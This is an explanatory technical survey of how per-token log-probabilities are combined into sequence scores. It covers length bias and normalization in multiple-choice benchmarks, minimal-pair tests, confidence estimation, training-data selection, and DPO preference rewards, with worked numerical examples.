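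The sum has the advantage that a shared opening cannot affect the result. Both answers about the seasons begin with "the", which has the same log-probability in each because the preceding text is the same, so it cancels when the program compares the sums. Under the mean, that token has a weight of one half in the short answer's score and one sixth in the long answer's. If its log-probability is -1.0, it lowers the short answer's mean by 0.50 and the long answer's by only 0.17.

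The argument for dividing by the number of tokens is that training usually averages the loss over tokens too. Dividing by characters or bytes makes the length independent of the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues object that this independence is irrelevant when one model ranks the answers to one question, since the tokenizer is the same for all of them. But it still matters if the tokenizer splits one answer into more tokens than another of similar length.

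PMI addresses a different problem. Some answers have a low probability because their wording is rare, whatever the question. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath" compared with "Bathtub". Subtracting the log-probability without the question removes that handicap. The subtraction works token by token:

$$\text{PMI}=\sum_t\left[\log P(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log P(a_t\mid u,a_{<t})\right].$$

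A token that is equally predictable with and without the question adds zero, so filler does not change the score. In the example, if "tilt" has a log-probability of -2.0 after the question and -9.0 without it, it contributes 7.0 of the 13.6 total.

By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities are consistent, ranking answers by PMI is the same as ranking them by $P(q\mid a)$, the probability of the question given the answer. PMI therefore ignores how probable each answer is without the question. This improves the ranking if that probability only reflects how common the wording is, but worsens it if the probability also helps indicate which answer is correct.

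### Effects on benchmark results

Gu and colleagues compared the four scores on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They wanted a common standard because published results for the same model and benchmark came from different and often undocumented setups. The models are now old, but the comparison isolates the effect of the score. The table gives the average accuracy across the 15 models, in percent, for six of the benchmarks.

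| Benchmark | Options | Raw sum | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 4 | 57.5 | 73.0 | **74.5** | 61.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 4 | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | **54.1** |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | **49.0** |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 4 | 77.0 | 76.5 | **78.7** | 70.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | **68.4** |
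| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 2 | 76.8 | 77.3 | **77.6** | 64.1 |

No score is best on every benchmark. PMI raises accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.0% to 54.1%, where guessing gives 25%, and was the best score there for all 15 models. On PIQA, it lowers accuracy from 76.8% to 64.1%. PIQA asks which of two ways to reach a practical goal is better, and a sensible way probably sounds more plausible than a silly one even without the goal. If so, PMI subtracts some of the evidence for the correct answer.

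The choice of scoring rule can also change which model looks better. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo-7B-0424 beats the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B 71.6% to 63.6% under the raw sum (`acc`). It loses 63.5% to 66.3% when scores are normalized per character (`acc_norm`), and 59.0% to 65.6% when they are normalized per token. Under PMI it leads again, 70.4% to 68.2%.

Normalization can do harm even when there is no length bias to correct. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions, and both answers are single tokens, so the raw sum has no length bias. But dividing by characters favors "yes" because it has one more letter than "no". If a model gives "no" a log-probability of -0.7 and "yes" -0.9, the scores per character, counting the leading space, are -0.233 for "no" and -0.225 for "yes", so the less probable answer wins. Dividing by characters raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 56.6% to 61.1% and lowered MPT-7B's from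 82.4% to 79.9%. Gu and colleagues treat the gains as accidental and leave BoolQ unnormalized.

The same problem can affect any classification task with labels of unequal length. *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) uses the harness to test models on Italian, and six of its ten tasks are multiple choice. In one of them, the model classifies tweets as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Suppose that, with the English labels, a model gives "mixed" a log-probability of -1.2 and "negative" -1.6. The raw sum selects "mixed", but the score per character selects "negative", which gets -0.18 while "mixed" gets -0.20. The length of a label is unrelated to the tweet's sentiment, so on tasks like this `acc_norm` can be lower than `acc` even though both use the same log-probabilities.

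Gu and colleagues use PMI for benchmarks whose answers contain unusual wording, no normalization for BoolQ, and per-character normalization for most of the rest. On average, these choices came within about one percentage point of the best score's accuracy on each benchmark. But they chose the scores partly by accuracy, and a score can raise accuracy for the wrong reason, as BoolQ shows.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, judge evaluation setups by other criteria: scores should rise as training proceeds, be well above chance, and rank the models in a stable order from one checkpoint to the next. They applied these criteria to 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. Within each language, the models differed only in their training data.

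Dividing by character count did best overall, but narrowly, winning 55% of its comparisons with otherwise identical setups. PMI won 66% of its comparisons on distance from chance, but only 18% on whether scores rose with training. For three larger models, PMI's win rate on distance from chance fell to 17%.

Character normalization has a larger lead on a second measure in the study, the average rating of all setups that use a given score, with 0.59 against 0.41 for both the raw sum and PMI. This comparison is less fair because the study's most informative metric, the probability of the correct answer, was available only with character normalization in three of the four languages. The average for character normalization therefore includes good setups that were not available with the other scores.

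In the paper, two complete setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of -0.6, where -1 would be a full reversal. The setups differed in five choices, including normalization. Normalization probably explains little of the reversal, because the setup that divided by characters scored answer letters, which all have the same length.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their criteria does not show that a setup measures the right thing. For example, a score with a strong length bias could rise steadily during training and rank models in the same order at every checkpoint.

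### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect, often a single word. Researchers use them to test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. Because the sentences are nearly identical, one extra token can determine which one scores higher.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used minimal pairs to test influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. They trained one model on a collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contain a particular construction. If only the first model passes a pair, it likely learned the rule from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions identify those sentences.

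The rule for combining per-token scores determines what counts as passing. The main analysis sums the log-probabilities, and an appendix repeats the tests with their mean. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two rows test facts rather than grammar. For these, the model has to rank the correct name first among 5 to 60 candidates in three differently worded sentences.

| Test | Full model, sum | Full model, mean | Filtered model, sum | Filtered model, mean |
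|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself/herself") | 75.0 | 62.1 | 49.9 | 49.6 |
| Negative polarity ("I'm (not) playing anymore") | 86.0 | 99.0 | 54.0 | 91.0 |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few/all cars") | 98.1 | 98.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?/Which ran girls?") | 58.7 | 58.7 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| Facts, Wikipedia model | 20.5 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 7.1 |
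| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8 | 7.4 | 15.1 | 8.9 |

The two rules give identical results in the third and fourth rows, as they always do when both sentences have the same number of tokens. They disagree in the first two rows, in opposite directions.

Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. In the pair "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore", the grammatical sentence is longer because it contains "not". Neither scoring rule handles this well, as an invented example shows. Suppose "I", "'m", "not" and "playing" have log-probabilities of -3.0, -1.5, -2.5 and -5.0, and leaving out "not" does not change the others. A model that has not learned the restriction on "anymore" gives the word -5.0 in both sentences. A model that has learned it gives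 "anymore" -4.0 after the negation and -6.0 without it.

| | Sum | Mean | "anymore" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule not learned: with "not" | -17.0 | **-3.40** | -5.0 |
| Rule not learned: without "not" | **-14.5** | -3.63 | -5.0 |
| Rule learned: with "not" | -16.0 | **-3.20** | **-4.0** |
| Rule learned: without "not" | **-15.5** | -3.88 | -6.0 |

The model that has learned the rule fails when its token scores are summed. The model that has not learned it passes when its scores are averaged, because "not" is easier to predict than the average token in the sentence and so raises the mean. Only the score for "anymore" by itself distinguishes the two models.

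The results in the table fit this pattern. Under the mean, the filtered model still passes 91% of the negative polarity pairs, even though its training data lacked the relevant sentences. Removing those sentences lowers accuracy by 32 points under the sum but only 8 under the mean. A model trained on just 68 million tokens scores 34% on the same pairs under the sum and 81% under the mean, so it appears either to be far worse than guessing or to have made good progress toward learning the rule. There are only 100 pairs, but gaps this large are not due to chance.

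With reflexives, the cause is the tokenizer, which splits "himself" into two tokens and keeps the other reflexives whole. As a result, the sum disfavours "himself" and the mean tends to favour it. The original GPT-2 models use a different tokenizer, and on the same pairs one scores 67.3% and the other 68.6% under both rules.

The choice of rule matters most for the factual questions. For the Wikipedia model, accuracy falls from 20.5% under the sum to 7.9% under the mean. A likely reason is that the later tokens of a long name are easy to predict once the name has begun. With dozens of candidates, these easy tokens often give some long wrong name a higher mean than the right answer. In the last row of the table, removing the supporting sentences lowers accuracy by 3.7 points under the sum but raises it by 1.5 under the mean. The rise is about nine of 601 facts, so it may be noise, but under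 the mean there is no sign that the model learned from those sentences.

The choice of rule affected the comparison between influence methods less than it affected the accuracies. Switching from the sum to the mean cut the number of usable reflexive pairs from 354 to 222 and the number of usable negative polarity pairs from 33 to 8. But under both rules, the influence method K-FAC was the best at finding the relevant training sentences on all four grammar tests.

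*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* offers a way to check for such effects by analysing two groups of verbs separately. Verbs in the first group have a two-token singular and a one-token plural, and the mean over-corrects for them. Verbs in the second group have one token in both forms. Early in training, models prefer the plural in both groups. The sum's bias toward shorter forms could explain this preference in the first group but not in the second. The paper attributes the preference to models first learning which form is more frequent, which is the plural for verbs other than "to be".

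### Truthfulness and stereotype tests

Several benchmarks relevant to alignment research use the same kind of scoring. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asks questions that many people answer with a misconception. Its multiple-choice version has two metrics, both computed from the summed log-probability of each answer's tokens. MC1 is the share of questions on which the one true option has the highest log-probability. MC2 is the total probability of the true reference answers divided by the total probability of all the true and false reference answers. MC2 is described as a normalized probability because it is normalized across answers, not for length.

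Truthful answers to such questions often need a qualification, which makes them longer. Suppose a true answer has ten tokens and a total log-probability of -12, and a false one has three tokens and a total of -6. The false answer has the higher total, so the model gets the question wrong under MC1, and MC2 is $e^{-12}/(e^{-12}+e^{-6})$, or about 0.2%. With per-token means of -1.2 and -2.0 instead of totals, the true answer would score higher and MC2 would be 69%.

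MC2 also depends on how the reference answers are worded. Adding a short true answer with a log-probability of -5 to the list raises MC2 under the sum from 0.2% to 73%, with no change in the model. A low MC2 can therefore mean that the model has learned the misconception or that the true answers on the list are long.

CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia, Vania and colleagues published in 2020, tests for social stereotypes with pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. The benchmark reports how often a model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher score, and 50% indicates no overall preference. Its original scoring method is for masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. The method hides the words that the two sentences share, one at a time, and adds up their log-probabilities. The words that name the group serve only as context and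 are not scored. Both sentences therefore have the same scored tokens, so the sum and the mean always rank them the same way.

This method does not carry over directly to models that read from left to right. The harness instead compares the summed log-probabilities of the whole sentences. If the group term comes in the middle, the sum has three parts:

$$\log P(\text{before})+\log P(\text{group term}\mid\text{before})+\log P(\text{after}\mid\text{before, group term}).$$

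The first part is the same for both sentences. The second depends on how common the group's name is and how many tokens it has, neither of which measures stereotyping. The third measures how strongly the model associates the group with what follows. Suppose the third part favours the stereotypical sentence by 0.8, but the name in that sentence has a log-probability 1.5 lower than the other name's. The total favours the less stereotypical sentence by 0.7, so the pair counts as evidence against bias.

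Dividing by length would not fix this, because the name would still be part of the score. It is unclear how much these effects change the published conclusions. The comparisons by Gu, Qian, Sindlinger and their colleagues show that the choice of rule can change scores by ten points or more, but they give no separate result for either benchmark.

### Ways to avoid the length problem

The simplest solution is to compare only candidates with the same number of tokens, so that the sum and the mean rank them the same way. But the tokenizer then determines which questions can be used. Two models with different tokenizers may need different sets of questions, and the restriction tends to exclude rare words and names because tokenizers split them more often. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, avoids this restriction by inserting each candidate into the first part of a sentence and scoring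 only the remainder, which is the same for both candidates. Normalization then makes no difference, but the method works only if the candidate is followed by text that depends on it.

For minimal pairs, researchers can score only the point where the sentences diverge. One version compares two different words after the same opening, as in "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". This ignores everything after those words, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that it still depends on how the tokenizer splits them. Another version compares the same word after two different openings, as with "anymore" in the example above. This removes the length problem, but many pairs have no such word.

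The most common alternative is to ask for a letter. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the program compares the log-probabilities of the four letters, each of which is a single token. The model can also consider the options together, so the test can include answers such as "none of the above", which cloze scoring cannot handle properly. But the model must also connect an answer to its letter, which small models often cannot do. On ARC-Challenge, Gu and colleagues found that Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Falcon-7B scored 27.2% with letters, close to guessing, and 49.7% with cloze scoring. One model they followed through training began to benefit from letters only after about 400 billion tokens.

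Scoring answer letters instead of answer text can also reverse a comparison. Falcon-7B is slightly ahead of StableLM2-1.6B with cloze scoring, 49.7% to 47.3%, but far behind with letters, 27.2% to 50.6%. Weak models may also favour one letter regardless of the question. Gu and colleagues run both formats and report the higher result. This gives each model a meaningful score, but two models' scores on the same benchmark may come from different formats.

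A hybrid format lists the options in the prompt without letters and scores the full text of each. Once the first few tokens show which option the model is repeating, the rest have probabilities near one and add almost nothing to the sum. This removes most of the penalty for long answers without requiring the model to use letters, although options that begin with the same words still share probability until their wording differs. Gu and colleagues report that its results usually fall between those of the other two formats. Qian and colleagues found the hybrid format the most informative for their three larger models on the Norwegian tasks, but cloze scoring remained better for the small ones.

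## Likelihood as a measure of confidence or data quality

Besides scoring the supplied answers in multiple-choice tests, researchers score the answers a model writes itself to predict which are right. A business can then act on the high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person. Developers use the same scores to select training data, on the theory that a model learns best from text it already finds fairly probable. Predicting correctness and selecting data both involve comparing texts that differ in length and style, so the aggregation rule matters at least as much as in multiple-choice tests.

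### What each rule assumes

The sum gives the probability that an answer is right if each token is correct with the probability the model gave it and any wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Under these assumptions, an answer of 20 tokens at 0.95 each has a 36% chance of being right. But a token can have a low probability because the same answer can be worded in several ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of one answer, and a longer answer usually has more such alternatives. The sum therefore tends to understate confidence in long answers.

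Using the mean assumes that a wrong answer is less predictable throughout, which is false for a fluent sentence with one wrong name. The minimum suits this case better. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which tries to predict whether generated code works, includes it because one low-confidence token may signal an unreliable output. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages the least probable 10% of tokens, because many of the high-probability tokens in a chain of reasoning are generic. Like a fixed quantile, this average does not drift with length as the minimum does.

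### Deciding when to use a larger model

Gupta and colleagues made an early comparison of these rules using cascades, in which a small model passes the inputs it is least confident about to a larger one. They used two sizes of FLAN-T5, a now old model family. The table shows the percentage by which each rule improved the trade-off between quality and the share of inputs passed on, compared with passing inputs on at random.

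| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Minimum | 0.4 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | -2.6 | -0.3 | -2.0 | +5.1 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | -13.1 | +3.6 | -13.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| French-English translation | +2.8 | -1.0 | +2.8 | -1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.7 | -5.2 | +7.1 | -9.0 | -9.7 | +5.2 |

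In translation, the sum's bias toward passing long outputs to the larger model was partly useful, because the longest translations often repeated a phrase over and over. The mean over-corrected and passed on short ones. A rule based on advance knowledge of how much the larger model would help also favoured passing on long outputs, but less strongly than the sum. The minimum picked out repetitions and unknown characters, while the 0.8 quantile picked out short translations, because later tokens are easier to predict.

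The best of three quantiles beat both the sum and the mean on MNLI and TriviaQA, but choosing it after seeing the results overstates its advantage. No single quantile worked on every dataset, and the sum was the best simple rule for the Swahili questions. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small network to combine several quantiles with the sum and the mean. This learned rule did best on three of the four datasets in the table, but it needs examples that show when the larger model helps.

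### Length in both the score and the label

To test a confidence score, researchers need to know which answers are right. They usually label answers automatically by comparing each with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a test can favour the wrong score if the score and the label both depend on length.

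Word-overlap labels often penalize correct answers for being longer than the reference. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer, recall divides it by the number in the reference, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has an F1 of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is only 0.29. Many published tests use a cutoff of 0.5, which would mark this correct answer as wrong.

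Labelling errors are fairly harmless if they have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are independent of the score among right answers and among wrong ones, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}-0.5=(a+b-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5).$$

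With $a=b=0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Both move toward chance, but the better score still has the higher AUROC.

This protection disappears when the errors depend on length. Suppose that half of all answers are short and half are long, and that half of each group are right. A score that ranks answers only by length then contains no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the labelling method wrongly rejects 40% of the long right answers and makes no other errors. Short answers make up 62.5% of those labelled right and 41.7% of those labelled wrong, so a score that ranks short answers higher has an observed AUROC of 0.60. A score that ranks long answers higher has an observed AUROC of 0.40. Collecting more data would not bring either value back to 0.5.

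Santilli and colleagues found that changing only the correctness measure changed the ranking of uncertainty methods. They tested eight methods with seven correctness measures on four question-answering datasets. The methods included the product of the token probabilities, perplexity, measures of disagreement between sampled answers, and probes. The answers came from Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B.

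The clearest sign of length bias came from two baselines that used only the answer's length, in tokens or characters. These baselines were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), but they came last when a language model judged the answers.

To find out which labels to trust, the researchers collected human judgments of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, with four annotators for each. The two model-based judges, a large language model and AlignScore (a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent), agreed with the annotators best. ROUGE-L recall with a cutoff of 1 came next. It ignores answer length, but it would score a list of guesses as correct if one of them matched the reference. For ROUGE-L F1, agreement depended heavily on the cutoff, and the best cutoff varied between datasets.

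A model judge can share other biases with a confidence method. One of the probes in the study was trained on labels from Qwen2.5-72B, which also served as the judge, so its results under that judge may overstate its performance. The low rank of the length baselines applies only to short factual questions. In other tasks, length can be real evidence about quality.

Vashurin and colleagues correct sequence scores for length by subtracting a fitted trend. They measured how well each score identifies bad outputs, on a scale where 0 means rejecting outputs at random and 1 means rejecting the worst ones first. In translation, where quality hardly depends on length, the correction improved the summed log-probability by 0.09 and perplexity by 0.05 on one quality metric. On school mathematics problems, it improved perplexity by 0.09 but did not improve the sum. Longer solutions to these problems were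 more often wrong, so the sum's tendency to rate longer outputs as worse was already helping, while perplexity's tendency to rate them as better was a source of error.

The correction adds back part of the trend based on quality labels, so any length bias in the labels carries over to the corrected score. This risk is small in mathematics, where a program can check the final number, and larger for summaries.

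### Which tokens to score

Much of what a model writes is not part of its answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model fill in two fields, a short answer and a detailed one, and graded only the short answer. About four-fifths of the generated tokens were in the detailed answer or the fixed syntax of the format.

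They computed the geometric mean of the token probabilities for both spans on 10,705 questions, nearly all from SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer. The table compares the results with three other confidence scores from the same model.

| Confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean over all generated tokens | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean over the short answer only | 0.80 |
| Confidence the model states with its answer | 0.57 |
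| The model's judgment of its answer in a separate call | 0.72 |
| Linear classifier on the activation at the last token | 0.88 |

Log-probabilities look worse than asking the model to judge its own answer if the scored span includes all tokens, but better if it includes only the short answer. A researcher who tested just one span could therefore reach either conclusion.

The drop to 0.64 probably came from the detailed answers, which vary in length and difficulty in ways unrelated to the grade. Dilution alone does not explain it, because equal filler in every output would not change their order.

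Scoring the right tokens did not make the score good enough for every use. A business that wanted 95% accuracy among the answers it accepts without review could accept 15.4% of answers using the log-probability of the short answer, compared with 62.1% using the linear classifier. At a 90% target, the gap was much smaller, with 71.8% accepted using the log-probability and 85.5% using the classifier. The classifier has the advantage of training on labelled answers, which the log-probability does not need.

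Choosing a span is harder when no field marks the answer. Bakman and colleagues weight tokens by their importance to the meaning. UQAC instead traces the model's attention back from the answer, selects the reasoning tokens that influenced it most, and multiplies their probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* tested whether those probabilities matter by replacing them all with one constant $c$. The score then becomes $c^S$, where $S$ is the number of selected tokens. With $c=0.95$, the score is 0.60 for 10 tokens and 0.21 for 30, whatever the tokens are.

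This replacement generally improved calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) for the Qwen2.5 models tested, so much of UQAC's apparent benefit came from counting tokens. The probabilities may still help tell right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. Alves and Vermeersch point out that a method that assigns every answer the average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

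Models that use search engines or other tools add more text that is easy to predict. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) finds that when agents search for information, the tokens they copy have a log-probability 0.50 higher on average than their other content tokens, which corresponds to a probability about 1.6 times as high. An agent can therefore raise its mean log-probability by quoting more, whether or not the quotation helps. However, the gap was larger in correct runs (0.61) than in incorrect ones (0.38), so removing all copied tokens could discard useful evidence.

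Scoring an agent that acts over several turns requires two aggregation rules, one to combine the tokens within a turn and one to combine the turns. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, score only the tokens of each action (a tool call or a message to the user) and leave out the reasoning before it. They multiply the token probabilities within each turn, then compare several ways to combine the turn scores.

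The results depended heavily on that second choice. On a set of 114 telecom support tasks, the first-turn score predicted GPT-4o mini's success with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.38 for the average over turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks, the AUROCs were 0.23 and 0.73, respectively. The study's uncertainty intervals are often wide, so these figures show that a rule that works for one agent can fail for another, but do not establish which rule is better for which model.

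### The least confident window

Long chains of reasoning contain many local dips in confidence, and a mean over thousands of tokens hides most of them. Fu and colleagues therefore score a chain by its least confident window of about 2,000 tokens. Their per-token score is the negative average log-probability of the most likely candidates for the next token. This score is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very low probabilities.

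Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this method on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 8,000 chains, 16 for each of 500 mathematics problems. The test measures how often a correct chain scores above an incorrect one for the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty cannot affect the result.

| Score | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
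|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Least confident window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Least confident window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did at least as well as the window score, which fell to about chance once Mallappa removed the part that length explains. Longer chains contain more windows, so their lowest window average tends to be lower. This matters even when each window averages 2,048 token scores, because confidence drifts slowly over a chain and averaging does not remove such drifts. If the scores were independent, averaging that many would leave so little variation that the number of windows would hardly matter.

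Mallappa also separated this effect from any difference between good and bad chains by taking chains of at least 6,144 tokens and computing the lowest window score over increasingly long opening parts of each. On MATH500, this score fell by 0.74 as the opening part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens within the same chains, which removes the slow drift but keeps every score, it fell by only 0.15. In random signals with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations, it fell by 1.10, so the drift is enough to produce the whole effect.

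Among correct MATH500 chains, lowest-window confidence had a rank correlation of -0.50 with length, compared with -0.08 for mean confidence, so taking the minimum creates most of the length bias there. On GSM8K, mean confidence also had a correlation of -0.50 with length. Three-quarters of those chains are shorter than one window, so their lowest-window confidence equals their mean confidence.

Shortening the window does not reliably help. On MATH500, a moving average over roughly 256 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.585 to 0.684, still below length alone, and on GSM8K no alternative beat the original window. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also finds that a related score, the average of the least confident 10% of windows, is sensitive to window length.

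The window score did not save computation in this test either. With half the tokens, a majority vote over fewer chains reached 90.0% accuracy on MATH500, while the best early-stopping rule reached 88.4%. The methods were nearly equal on GSM8K. Fu and colleagues reported their gains for much larger models and harder problems, where the relation between length and correctness may differ. Mallappa's results do not rule out those gains, but they make it hard to attribute them to confidence without comparing against length.

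### Selecting training data

Developers often train a small model on reasoning written by larger ones. They can generate many solutions to each problem and keep those that the small model assigns the highest mean log-probability per token. Summing the log-probabilities instead would mostly select the shortest solutions. Using the minimum would make the score depend on the most surprising token, and even a good solution has surprising tokens wherever it starts a new line of thought. The mean avoids both problems, but it has a bias that depends on how the solution is divided into steps.

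Wang and colleagues studied this bias with 800 mathematics problems. Four large models each wrote five solutions to every problem, for 16,000 solutions. A base model with 4 billion parameters scored them, and four selection methods each kept its top five of the 20 solutions to each problem. All four methods preferred solutions with longer steps. Two of them, mean log-probability and perplexity, always produce the same ranking, so the agreement is among three distinct methods. The total length of a solution had a much weaker effect than the length of its steps.

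The cause is that averaging dilutes the low log-probability of each step's first token. This token is hard to predict because the reasoning could continue in many directions. In the earlier example, "But again, only some cases are covered", the eight log-probabilities are -6.69, -4.38, -2.46, -0.96, -1.29, -0.81, -0.11 and -0.53. Without the first token, their mean rises from -2.15 to -1.51.

The same change moves the 67-token step that opens with the same two words from -0.41 to about -0.33, so the gap between the two steps shrinks from 1.74 to about 1.18. In this example, the first token accounts for only about a third of the difference. The second token is also improbable in both steps, and it still counts toward both scores after the first token is dropped.

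Let $Z$ be the share of a solution's tokens that come first in their step, $F$ the mean log-probability of those tokens, and $R$ the mean log-probability of the rest. By the dilution formula, the overall mean is $ZF+(1-Z)R$. If $F$ is far below $R$, dividing the same number of tokens into fewer steps lowers $Z$ and raises the overall mean, even if $F$ and $R$ stay the same.

One of the selection methods, Local LP, averages the tokens within each step and then averages the steps. This gives first tokens even more weight when step lengths vary. In a solution made of the two steps above, first tokens are 2 of 75 tokens, or 2.7%. Under Local LP, their combined weight is 7.0%, mainly because the short step has only eight tokens.

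Wang and colleagues tested two corrections. ASLEC-DROP uses $R$ alone, so it ignores the first token of every step. ASLEC-CASL keeps the first tokens but fits the mean log-probability as a linear function of $F$, $R$ and $Z$, then subtracts the estimated effect of their share, $Z$. The fitted coefficient on $Z$ was -0.68 across all the solutions. Steps of 15 tokens instead of 60 raise $Z$ by 0.05, so the correction adds 0.034 to the score of the solution with shorter steps. This is small, but the mean log-probabilities of long solutions can be close enough for it to change which ones are selected.

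The researchers then trained four models on the selected solutions and repeated the experiment with a second, larger set of problems. Compared with Local LP, ASLEC-DROP raised average accuracy by 6.28 percentage points and ASLEC-CASL by 9.08. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on solutions to the 800 problems, accuracy on MATH500 was 64.7% with Local LP, 80.6% with ASLEC-DROP and 81.6% with ASLEC-CASL.

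Another of their experiments suggests why the gains were so large. They selected the solutions with the *lowest* ASLEC-CASL scores, which should be the worst choices. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on each selection from the 800 problems.

| Selection | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Local LP score | 19.2 | 20.8 | 71.6 | 34.1 |
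| Lowest ASLEC-CASL score | 29.2 | 28.3 | 77.4 | 39.7 |
| Highest ASLEC-CASL score | 31.7 | 30.8 | 80.0 | 42.8 |

Even the solutions with the lowest corrected scores were better training data than those with the highest Local LP scores. The same was true of the other three models on all four benchmarks, although one difference was only 0.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding a harmful preference rather than from finding solutions that suit the model.

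That preference may involve more than step length. Wang and colleagues report that the uncorrected methods took too many solutions from a single source model, while their own selections were spread more evenly. The large models divide their reasoning into steps differently, so a bias toward long steps also favors particular source models. Some of the gain could therefore come from more varied sources. Repeating the selection with a fixed number of solutions from each source model would separate the effect of source variety from that of step length.

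## Summed and length-normalized rewards in preference optimization

When training data is selected by mean log-probability, the score determines which texts a model learns from. In preference optimization, the sequence score is part of the training loss, so how per-token scores are combined also affects how strongly each response changes the model.

Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, as judged by a person or another model. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model on these examples and then trains the language model to produce responses that get high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It computes a reward from the language model's own probabilities and trains on the examples directly.

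### The reward as a sum over tokens

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference, the implicit reward of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t,\qquad d_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

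Here $d_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$, and the sum follows from the chain rule of probability. A higher value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. The margin of a pair is $\Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$, and its loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so every log-ratio and margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69.

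Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02, and $\beta=0.1$. A 300-token response then has a reward of 0.6 and a 100-token response 0.2. If the long response is preferred, the margin is 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.51. If the short response is preferred, the margin is -0.4 and the loss rises to 0.91. With the mean log-ratio instead of the sum, both responses have a reward of 0.002 and the margin is zero.

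Summing the per-token log-ratios lets the model lower its loss without learning anything about quality. Suppose that judges prefer the 300-token response in 60% of pairs and the 100-token response in the rest. If training could change only a single log-ratio shared by all tokens, the average loss would be lowest at a log-ratio of 0.0203, where the predicted probability that judges prefer the longer response, $\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.6$, matches the actual rate. Under the mean, a shared log-ratio cannot change any margin, so it cannot lower the loss.

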